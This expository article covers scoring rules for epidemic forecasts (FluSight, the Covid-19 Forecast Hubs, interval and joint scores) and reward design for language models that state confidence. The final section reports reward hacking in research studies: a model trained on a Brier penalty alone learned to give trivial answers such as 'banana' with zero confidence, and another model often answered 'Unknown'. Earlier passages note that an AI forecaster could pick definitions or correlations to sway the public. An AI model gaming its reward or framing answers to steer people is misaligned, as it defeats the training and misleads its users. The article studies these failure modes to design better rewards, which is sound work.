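Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose. He was more concerned that teams could do it by accident, because they commonly tune their models to the measure a contest uses. A team could arrive at sharpened forecasts this way without noticing. At least one group avoided this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) reported both scores but used the ordinary one to set the weights in the group's combined model, partly because it was proper. Training an AI forecaster on the multibin score would be the same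 kind of tuning, but much more thorough.

Nicholas Reich and seven colleagues, including Matthew Biggerstaff and Michael Johansson of CDC, replied to the letter in the same journal. Their main consideration was the one in their title, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. They already knew the score was improper, since Reich and others had mentioned it in an earlier paper, which defended the score as measuring "accuracy of practical significance". An official can understand a statement that a team gave 74% to the range within half a point of the truth, but it is harder to explain what giving 12% to the correct tenth of a point means.

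That is a good reason to publish the figure, but not to rank teams by it. Bracher suggested ranking by a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and reporting more readable measures alongside. CDC changed the rule so that from 2019/20 FluSight counted only the correct bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. Bracher and Reich later co-wrote a guide to scoring, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). It describes the multibin score as easier for practitioners to interpret and lists its impropriety as the disadvantage.

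The guide points out a smaller flaw that remained after the change. FluSight raised any score below −10 to −10, so that one outcome with a reported probability of zero would not give a team an average of minus infinity. This floor makes the log score improper too. A forecaster can report zero for an unlikely outcome and move that probability to the other categories, risking a score of only −10. Doing so improves its expected score if it considers the outcome less likely than about 1 in 8,100. Below that point the log score loses its main advantage over the Brier score, its sensitivity to very small probabilities.

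The Brier Index, a newer score for AI forecasters, has a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, introduced it as a rescaled Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index amounts to the absolute error, which is improper. The institute acknowledged the mistake and published an addendum explaining why it did not affect the ForecastBench ranking.

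### Letting the forecaster draw the lines

Counting only the correct bin makes honesty the best policy for a given set of bins. It does not help if the forecaster also chooses the bins. Suppose a forecaster gives a mild flu season a probability of 0.5, a moderate one 0.3 and a severe one 0.2. Its honest report has an expected log score of

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.03.

If the forecaster merges the last two categories into "moderate or severe", its honest probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and its expected score rises to −0.69. If it merges all three, it can give the single remaining category a probability of 1 and score 0, the highest possible score.

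An obvious fix is to compare the forecaster with a baseline that gives every category the same probability. This baseline scores ln(1/3) = −1.10 with three categories and ln(1/2) = −0.69 with two.

| Categories | Honest probabilities | Expected log score | Expected gain over equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild / moderate / severe | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.03 | 0.07 |
| Mild / moderate or severe | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
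| Mild or moderate / severe | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Any season | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three-way report now scores 0.07, against 0 for the even split, but the forecaster would score higher still by merging mild with moderate. It could also add three categories that it considers impossible. The ignorant baseline would then spread its probability over six categories instead of three, and the forecaster's expected gain would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. Every report in these examples is honest, and the forecaster improves its score only by changing which outcomes it assigns probabilities to, much as forecasters on public platforms could by choosing easy questions. A language model that picks its own answer to a question and then states its confidence in that answer has some of the same freedom.

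A better solution is to set the baseline's probability for each detailed outcome in advance, and merge the baseline's categories whenever the forecaster merges its own. If the baseline gives a third each to mild, moderate and severe, it gives two-thirds to "moderate or severe". The forecaster then expects to gain 0.07 from the three-way report, 0.06 from separating mild seasons from the rest, and 0.04 from separating severe seasons from the rest. Merging categories can never raise the expected gain over a baseline of this kind. However, somebody other than the forecaster still has to choose the detailed outcomes and their baseline probabilities.

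Bin width affects scores even when forecasters report their true beliefs. A forecaster who thinks that every level of illness between 2% and 3% is equally likely expects a log score of −2.30 with bins 0.1 percentage points wide, and −0.69 with bins 0.5 points wide. Scores from contests with different bins are therefore not comparable. The same problem can arise within one contest. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* notes that seasons with more flu tended to get lower scores under FluSight's equal bins. To correct for this, the researchers stretched or shrank the bins for their own local data until each season peaked in the same bin as CDC's figure for the surrounding region.

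Finer bins also weaken the Brier score's incentives. De Haan (2020), in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space*, proved that the expected penalty added by a dishonest report shrinks towards zero as the bins get finer. For example, a forecaster might think that every bin is equally likely but report a 75% chance that the outcome will be in the lower half of the range. With ten bins, this adds 0.025 to the expected Brier penalty (summed over all the bins). With a hundred bins, the same report adds only 0.0025. Under the log score, it adds 0.14 to the expected penalty in both cases.

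De Haan's solution is to keep the partition secret until the forecaster has reported. The organizer then draws a partition at random, which sorts the possible outcomes into groups and divides each group into subgroups. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the actual outcome is in the subgroup that the report made most likely within its group. In de Haan's example, a forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. An honest report wins the prize 67.2% of the time, and a report of 56%, 20% and 24% wins it 61% of the time. But a report of 40%, 35% and 25% wins exactly as often as the honest one, because both make the same subgroups most likely in every possible draw. So the method leaves the forecaster a good deal of discretion when there are few outcomes. More outcomes allow more comparisons, and de Haan proves that for a continuous quantity, with a suitable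 way of drawing the partitions, only the honest report is best.

### Scores that take account of distance

FluSight's organizers wanted a forecast that was nearly right to score better than one that was far off. The ordinary log score doesn't make this distinction, but other proper rules do. For ordered categories, the usual choice is the ranked probability score. It treats each boundary between categories as a separate yes/no question, whether the outcome will fall below it, and adds up the Brier penalties. Because the Brier score is strictly proper at each boundary, only the honest report minimizes the expected total.

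The earlier forecaster, who gives weeks 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, would honestly report a 30% chance that the peak will come by week 3 and a 70% chance that it will come by week 4. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at each boundary, or 0.42 in total. Claiming to be certain of week 4 would mean reporting 0% and 100% instead, which raises the expected penalty to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60. The score still penalizes near misses less than distant ones. If the season peaks in week 4, a team that was certain of week 5 gets a penalty of 1, and a team that was certain of week 9 gets a penalty of 5. The ordinary log score would be minus infinity for both.

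The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for quantities that can take any value, with infinitely many boundaries in place of a few. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the outcome, the penalty is

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 once x reaches y and 0 before that. A forecast that consists of a single number gets a penalty equal to its distance from the outcome, so the score is in the same units as the thing forecast, such as hospital beds. Extra bins are no longer a problem, because a boundary counts for less when it is closer to its neighbors.

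The log score and the CRPS both reward honesty, but they can rank two bad forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centered on 60 cases with a slightly narrower one centered on 80, in a week that turns out to have 190. The first gets the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gives extreme values a little more probability. The second does better on an approximation to the CRPS calculated from a set of quantiles, with a penalty of 88.9 against 105.3 (corrected figures from Bracher and colleagues, 2022). If the cases were patients who needed beds, a hospital that planned for the worst 5% of outcomes would have prepared 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, which is still too few but closer to the 190 needed. Bracher and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the consequences of different kinds of error,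 which are for public health officials and the public to judge.

Measuring distance also means choosing a scale. When forecasts are scored on plain counts, an error of 100 patients matters as much in a small state as in California, so large states dominate the average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues found in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that taking logarithms of the counts before scoring changes how models rank. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 200 when the answer is 100 is about as bad as predicting 2,000 when the answer is 1,000. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used this scale to score FluSight's forecasts, which have covered hospital admissions since 2021/22. Honest reports get the best expected score on either scale if the organizers choose it in advance, but the choice affects which team wins and which places a team has most reason to study.

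### What counts as a severe season

Most people outside public health want to know whether a flu season will be bad, not 131 probabilities, and that requires a definition of "bad". CDC classifies flu seasons as low, moderate, high or very high severity using three indicators: outpatient visits for flu-like illness, hospitalization rates, and the share of deaths due to flu. CDC's *2025-2026 United States Flu Season* explains that the agency calculates three thresholds for each indicator from past seasons, at roughly the 50th, 90th and 98th percentiles. A season is moderate, high or very high if at least two of the three indicators peak above the corresponding threshold.

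CDC's *Past Flu Season Severity Assessments* classifies 21 seasons between 2003–04 and 2024–25, of which five were low severity, twelve moderate, four high and none very high. A forecaster who knows only this record would put the probability that next season will be severe at 76% (16 in 21) if "severe" means moderate or worse, 19% (4 in 21) if it means high or worse, and close to zero if it means very high. All three answers are honest, and under a strictly proper rule each would have the best expected score on its own question. But a headline giving a 76% chance of a severe flu season will probably lead more people to get vaccinated than one giving 19%.

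Around the new year of 2026, CDC classified the 2025–26 season as "moderately severe", as KSL's *CDC says 2025-26 flu season 'moderately severe' as cases hit 11 million* reported. Moderate is the second-lowest of CDC's four severity labels, but many readers would take the phrase to mean that the season was severe. A forecast question also has to specify the age group, since CDC has classified five seasons as high severity for people aged 65 and over but only four for the population as a whole. It needs a date too, because the first label can be provisional. Contemporary Pediatrics' *2022-2023 influenza season classified as high severity* reported a CDC classification based on preliminary data. FluSight avoided this problem in its illness forecasts by scoring every team against the data as they stood in week 28.

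If someone asks an AI forecaster how likely a severe season is without defining "severe", the forecaster has to choose a definition. It could answer 76% or 19%, depending on whether it preferred the public to be alarmed or calm, and cite the same CDC record for both. The person asking can prevent this by naming a threshold. A better option is to ask for the probability of each of CDC's four labels and use the ranked probability score to score them jointly, which covers all three thresholds. Readers can then add up the probabilities of the categories that matter to them. The forecaster no longer chooses the definition, but whoever writes the headline still has to choose which probability to report.

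With human forecasters, the choice of categories can also change the probabilities. In experiments published in 2005, the psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that people tended towards giving every listed category an equal share, so their stated probabilities depended on how the researchers had divided up the possibilities. Suppose someone believes a severe season has a 10% chance, but reports a figure halfway between this belief and an equal share. Asked to choose between "severe" and "not severe", they will say 30%. If the list splits "not severe" into three categories, they will say 17.5%. A strictly proper rule would penalize these reports if the person had a fixed belief of 10%. But people may have no settled probability until they see the list, in which case even an honest report depends partly on the choice of categories.

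## Covid-19 forecasts made of many separate parts

Fixed categories only work if the organizer knows roughly where the outcome will fall. Covid-19 numbers varied too much between places and weeks for that, so the forecasting projects set up in 2020 and 2021 collected quantiles instead. For each quantile, the probability is set in advance, and the forecaster gives the number that the outcome has that probability of not exceeding. A team whose 90% quantile for next week's deaths is 500 thinks there is a 90% chance of 500 deaths or fewer.

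The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began collecting forecasts in April 2020. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the format. For deaths, a team could give 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for the country and each state, up to 20 weeks ahead. For cases, the Hub also accepted forecasts for more than 3,000 counties, but it took only seven quantiles, up to eight weeks ahead, to keep the files manageable. By May 2022 the Hub held 92 million predictions from 110 models.

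The European Hub, which started in 2021, covered weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead, again with 23 quantiles per forecast (*The influence of ensemble size and composition*). A team that forecast every outcome made 256 separate forecasts a week, containing 5,888 numbers, none of which described how any two outcomes were related.

### The weighted interval score

Both Hubs used the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) still calls the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. As Bracher and colleagues explain, it treats the quantiles as pairs. The 5% and 95% quantiles, for example, mark the ends of a 90% interval. Each interval has a penalty equal to its width, plus a charge if the outcome falls outside. The charge is the distance by which the interval missed, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval.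 With K intervals and a median m, the full score for an outcome y is

(½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2 × penalty) over the intervals) / (K + ½).

Suppose a team's median is 100 deaths, its 50% interval is 80 to 130 and its 90% interval is 50 to 200. Then 150 people die. The 50% interval is 50 wide and missed by 20, so its penalty is 50 + 4 × 20 = 130. The 90% interval contains the outcome, so its penalty is just its width, 150. The score is

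(½ × 50 + 0.25 × 130 + 0.05 × 150) / 2.5 = 26.

Lower is better, and the units are deaths. A team that had given only the median would have scored 50.

The same score can be written as an average over the quantiles, which makes it easier to see why honest forecasts get the best expected score. Raising the 95% quantile by one death worsens the score by 5 units if the outcome turns out to be below it and improves it by 95 units if the outcome is above it. These effects cancel out on average when the forecaster thinks the outcome is 19 times as likely to be below the quantile as above it, which is what a 95% quantile means.

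### Between the quantiles and beyond them

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes the weighted interval score as strictly proper, while Bracher and colleagues call it proper. The second description is safer because the score rewards honest reporting of each quantile but can't distinguish between two beliefs with the same quantiles.

In the example, the team gave a 25% chance to a death toll between 100 and 130. It might think every number in that range equally likely, or be nearly sure that a toll in that range would be close to 130. This rarely matters much. The gap above the highest quantile is more serious, because the forecast doesn't specify where the last 1% of the probability lies. If the 99% quantile for hospital patients is 500, the last 1% could sit at 600 or at 10,000. The report and its score would be identical, but the expected number of patients would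 differ by 94, and only the second forecast includes a possible catastrophe. An AI forecaster asked afterwards to describe the worst case could give either number.

The log score would penalize a forecaster for misplacing the 1% of probability beyond each outermost quantile, but it can't be calculated from quantiles alone. Bracher and colleagues think an analyst could probably fill the gaps between quantiles reasonably. Beyond the outermost quantiles, the analyst would have to make up the tails of someone else's forecast. With more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals, and these outcomes have a large effect on an average log score.

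### Counting deaths or counting doublings

Like FluSight, a Hub must decide whether to score the counts or their logarithms. Suppose a country has 100 cases a week and will have 200 a week in two weeks. One model predicts 100 and another predicts 400. On the ordinary scale the errors are 100 and 200, so the model that missed the growth scores better. On a logarithmic scale the errors are equal, because each model is wrong by a factor of two.

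Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from seven models in the European Hub, made between March 2021 and December 2022, on both scales. The models' ranking on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score changed noticeably. The logarithmic scale penalised models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing its peak. On that scale, one model of case numbers that tended to overshoot did much better. The Hub's simple baseline did worse because it often gave some probability to zero cases, and zero is far from any other number in relative terms. The Hub's combined forecast came first on both scales, so the choice of scale would not have mattered to someone who followed only that forecast.

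As with the flu forecasts, honest reporting gets the best expected score whether the organizer scores the original numbers or their logarithms. This no longer holds if the organizer instead takes the logarithm of the finished score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, reporting a spread of 0.9 scored best under that method.

Averages are less robust than quantiles. If 100 and 400 cases are equally likely, the mean is 250, but the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error on the logarithmic scale is 200.

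### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each have a 10% chance of overflowing next week. These are marginal probabilities, the chance of each event alone. They do not determine the joint probabilities, the chance of each combination of events.

| How the hospitals are related | Both overflow | Exactly one overflows | Neither overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overflow together | 0% | 20% | 80% |
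| Independent | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Always overflow together | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In every row, an honest forecaster reports 10% for each hospital and expects a total Brier penalty of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If an official then asks how likely it is that both will overflow, an AI forecaster can give any answer from 0 to 10% without contradicting its scored forecasts. If the answer is 0%, the hospitals can plan to take each other's patients, but if it is 10%, they always overflow together and need somewhere else to send them. The chance that at least one hospital overflows could be anything from 10% to 20% with two hospitals, and anything from 10% to 100% with ten hospitals at 10% each. It would be 65% if the ten were independent.

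Separate forecasts for each week have the same problem. Suppose cases are equally likely to be 100 or 200 in each of the next two weeks. Cases will stay level if the two weeks always match, and will either double or halve if they never do. The weekly forecasts are identical in both situations, which is why Bosse and colleagues could not score growth from one week to the next using the Hubs' quantiles. Bracher and colleagues note that separate weekly forecasts also tend to give a poor picture of peak demand for healthcare. Better models alone would not have solved this. One of the US Hub's combined forecasts took the median of the teams' figures separately for each place, week and quantile, so it could not express links between weeks.

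AI models that forecast time series face the same difficulty. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that a model can be accurate about each date separately and still predict poorly whether a quantity will cross a threshold and how long it will stay past it.

### Scoring the combinations

One way to remove this freedom is to treat the four combinations (both hospitals, only the first, only the second, neither) as the categories and apply a strictly proper rule. Suppose the forecaster knows that the two hospitals always overflow together. Its honest report has an expected log score of

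0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325.

If it reports the probabilities for independent hospitals instead, it expects

0.1 ln 0.01 + 0.9 ln 0.81 = −0.650,

which is twice as bad, although both reports give each hospital the correct 10%.

Twenty hospitals have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes. For quantities such as deaths, the joint log score needs a density, a formula for how likely each combination of values is relative to the others. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, point out that many forecasters don't have a density because their models produce a set of simulated futures instead. Methods for estimating a density from these simulations work less well as the number of quantities grows.

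The joint log score is useful where a density is available. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) built a small neural network that forecasts five weather variables together as a normal distribution, whose density has a simple formula, and tested it at 96 Korean weather stations. When they removed the correlations without changing each variable's own forecast, the joint log score worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, which is like giving the weather that occurred 10 to 100 times less probability. This is probably partly because two of the variables, air pressure at the station and at sea level, are almost the same thing. For a rare combination of hot and dry weather, replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score only slightly, and usually for the better. So a good joint score does not guarantee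 a good forecast of the particular combination somebody cares about.

Forecasters who have only simulated futures often use the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. It is the average distance between the simulated futures and what happened, minus half the average distance between one simulated future and another. The score is strictly proper, but *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports the criticism that it responds weakly to errors about how quantities are related, and *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) makes the same criticism about traffic forecasts. In the hospital example, if we count an overflow as 1 and its absence as 0, the expected energy score is 0.127 for the honest report and 0.137 for the report that treats the hospitals as independent.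 That is an increase of about 7%, whereas the same mistake doubled the log penalty.

Ziel and Berk partly defend the energy score. They argue that a difference in scores matters if a statistical test can detect it, and that its size means little by itself. In their simulations, the energy score did comparably well at detecting wrong relationships. That should reassure someone comparing two models over many forecasts. It is less reassuring about an AI forecaster that has some other reason to misstate how events are related, because doing so would still worsen its score very little.

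The variogram score focuses on the relationships between quantities by comparing the forecast and actual gaps between each pair. It is proper but not strictly proper. A forecast 100 patients too high at every hospital would get the same score as the correct one, because the gaps would not change.

Asking directly for the joint probability that matters is often simpler. The official can ask for the chance that each hospital overflows and the chance that both do. If all three answers are scored with the Brier score, the AI forecaster has one best answer to each, and together they determine the whole table. With twenty hospitals there are 190 pairs, so the official will have to choose which ones to ask about. For the peak of an epidemic, Bracher and colleagues suggest asking for the highest weekly count over a coming period.

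### Which summaries a rule can reward

Quantiles are one way to summarize a forecast. A summary is called elicitable if, under some scoring rule, reporting its true value gives a better expected score than any other report. The mean is elicitable because reporting it gives the lowest average squared error. Quantiles are elicitable too, except when several numbers qualify as the same quantile.

The variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, is not elicitable by itself. Suppose a rule did make the true variance the only best report. Then a forecaster certain of 0 patients and another certain of 10 would each do best by reporting a variance of zero. For any report, a third forecaster who thinks 0 and 10 equally likely has an expected score equal to the average of the other two's. Zero would therefore be the third forecaster's best report too, even though its true variance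 is 25.

The problem goes away if the forecaster reports its mean as well. The Dawid–Sebastiani score for a reported mean m and variance s is

ln s + (y − m)²/s,

and its expected value is lowest when both reports are true. There is also a version for several quantities that covers how each pair varies together. As Ziel and Berk note, it is still not strictly proper for the whole forecast, since it ignores everything else about the distribution.

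### Unsure of the probability itself

Two forecasters can both give overflow a 50% chance and mean different things. The first is sure that the chance is 50%. The second thinks it is either 10% or 90%, depending on how severe a new variant is, and considers both equally likely. A second-order forecast would show the difference by assigning a probability to each possible chance of overflow.

No score based on a single outcome can make the honest report uniquely best for both forecasters. Each expects an overflow half the time, so any given report has the same expected score for both, and the best report for one is also best for the other.

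Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that two broad classes of rules that researchers use to train machine-learning models to make such reports are not proper. One class pushes a model to report too much certainty about its probabilities, and the other pushes it to report too little. The second class includes the rule used in a well-known method called deep evidential regression. They suggest the problem arises because the rules compare a statement about probabilities with an outcome, and nobody ever observes the probability.

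Joint forecasts can recover some of the lost information. Suppose the new variant affects two hospitals in the same way, and their overflows are otherwise independent. The first forecaster puts the chance that both overflow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The second puts it at the average of 1% and 81%, which is 41%. Under a strictly proper rule for the combinations, each forecaster would expect its best score from reporting its own figure.

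A forecaster might instead be unable to settle on one probability, and say only that the chance is between 50% and 70%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a rule proper for such ranges if the honest range has at least as good an expected score as any other report, whichever probability in the range is used to calculate it. They prove that only a rule that gives every report the same score can meet this condition. Part of the reason is that the range and a plain report of 60% must have the same expected score if the chance is 60%. The range must do at least as well as the plain report, or a forecaster with the range would have a reason to narrow it. The plain report must also do at least as well as the range, or a forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 60% would have a reason to report the range.

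Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. This person announces that, after seeing the range, they will draw a random weight, use it to average the two ends into one probability, and act on that probability. The forecaster receives a share of the benefit. If every weight is possible and each probability calls for a different action, the honest range is the only best report. The second condition fails for simple choices, such as whether to open a field hospital, because many probabilities lead to the same action. The forecaster must also judge its own prospects by the same random weights. If it privately settled on the midpoint instead, it would do best to report a plain 60%.

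## Language models trained to state their confidence

In the forecasts described so far, someone other than the forecaster usually wrote the list of possible answers, but a language model often gets only a question. If it is asked who will be confirmed as Ukraine's next prime minister, it has to come up with a name, and can then state how likely that name is to be right. A strictly proper rule can reward honesty about that probability, but the model also chooses the claim it gives a probability for, and some choices make a perfect score easy to get.

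### Confidence before any special training

Language models are first trained with a strictly proper scoring rule. In this stage, called pretraining, a model is given a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is the log score with the sign changed. Reporting honest probabilities therefore minimizes its expected loss. But these are probabilities of what a writer would put next, and a common mistake can be more likely to come next than the truth.

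Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that pretraining also gives models meaningful confidence in whole answers. They sampled many answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If 70% of the samples named Paris, they took the model's confidence in that answer to be 70%. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

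The proposed explanation is part proof and part conjecture. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and pretraining probably makes such easy improvements. The explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. As Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, calibration became unreliable when models reasoned step by step before answering. It also became unreliable after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

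Language models trained on questions with checkable answers usually receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess on hard exam questions.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

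In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward for both correctness and calibration. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

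p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The bracketed term is the expected Brier penalty from the original proof. Whatever answer the model gives, it does best to report q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

The Brier penalty would not be enough without the point for correctness. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right would then score −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest, at zero, when p is 0 or 1. A model that is 90% sure of the right answer would average −0.09, but it could get a perfect 0 by giving a useless answer, such as "banana", and honestly reporting a confidence of 0. Forecasters who skip hard questions exploit the same feature of the score, but a model that writes its own claims can always find an easy one.

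Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty brings the problem back, even if a correct answer still earns a point. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under each scheme.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
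| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for "banana". A serious answer has to be about 65% likely to be right before it scores better than "banana".

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for rewards in which a correct answer earns λ points instead of 1. The most likely answer is always the best one to give if, at every level of confidence, the penalty after a correct answer exceeds the penalty after a wrong answer by no more than λ. For the Brier penalty this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point is just enough. With half a point, "banana" would beat every answer with less than an even chance of being right. For the log penalty the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit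 as p approaches zero. No λ is large enough, which is why the theorem requires a bounded rule. In practice, though, a large λ would come close. If a correct answer earned ten points, "banana" would beat only answers with less than about a 1 in 8,100 chance of being right.

Even under the Brier version, the model has some discretion. If two answers are equally likely, it can give either. It also reports a probability only for the answer it chose, so a model that gives one answer 40% doesn't have to say how the other 60% is divided. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to have a model list and score every possible answer.

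### What the trained models did

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one, both or neither, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They also trained versions of the model with other rewards and tested every version on HotpotQA and on six datasets of other kinds of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

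| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with half a point for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
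| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone gave 90% to 100% confidence on almost everything and was right 63% of the time, hence its calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Giving half a point for "I don't know" helped much less, probably because it trains a model only to tell whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

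The model trained on the Brier penalty alone started from the correctness-only model, which had 63% accuracy, and learned the "banana" strategy of giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its calibration was perfect, which shows that a calibration figure means little unless we know what the model claimed.

Despite the theory, the log penalty did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. It did on a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed to be very uncertain, in which the model saw at most five draws from a set of five options and had to guess the next. The model trained with the log penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, while the one trained with the Brier penalty made valid guesses and was right 34% of the time.

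An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to one of these questions, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Training on real events

The same approach can train forecasters if the questions concern events that happened after the model's pretraining ended. A yes/no question fixes the claim in advance, so the Brier penalty is enough by itself. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on questions from Polymarket and computer-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts per question had a Brier score of 0.190. The model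 scored 0.215 before this training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The market's prices did better than all of these, at 0.151.

Later projects started from stronger models. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reported training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's Metaculus Baseline score, where always answering 50% scores 0, from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. *FutureWorld* (2026) applied a Brier reward to live questions for eight consecutive days.

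A forecaster also needs to find good evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to search a dated news archive before each forecast, and to forecast the same event on several dates. Many of their questions had more than two possible answers, and they added up the squared errors for all the answers to each question. Giving every answer an equal chance scored 0.771 on this scale, where lower is better. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, through both better searching and better use of what it found.

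Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, let the model choose its own answer. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 short-answer questions, such as the one about Ukraine's prime minister. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer with a name or place and state its confidence. On 302 questions about later events, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size that had not had this training.

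### When training misses the best answer

Chandak and colleagues first tried a reward they called the Brier score. It is the combined reward above, including the point for correctness, so a serious guess always has a higher expected reward than an answer that is certain to be wrong. Yet the trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 about 40% of the time.

The model probably answered "Unknown" so often because the expected reward for an honest guess, p², is almost flat near zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, so the model had little to gain by guessing. When Chandak and colleagues added a second point for a correct answer, the expected reward became p + p², or 0.0525 at 5%, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Honest answers were optimal under both rewards, but the model made these guesses only when the reward for them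 was larger.

A problem in the training algorithm can also change which stated confidence is optimal. Many of these projects used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that earned more than the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a strictly proper reward encourage false certainty.

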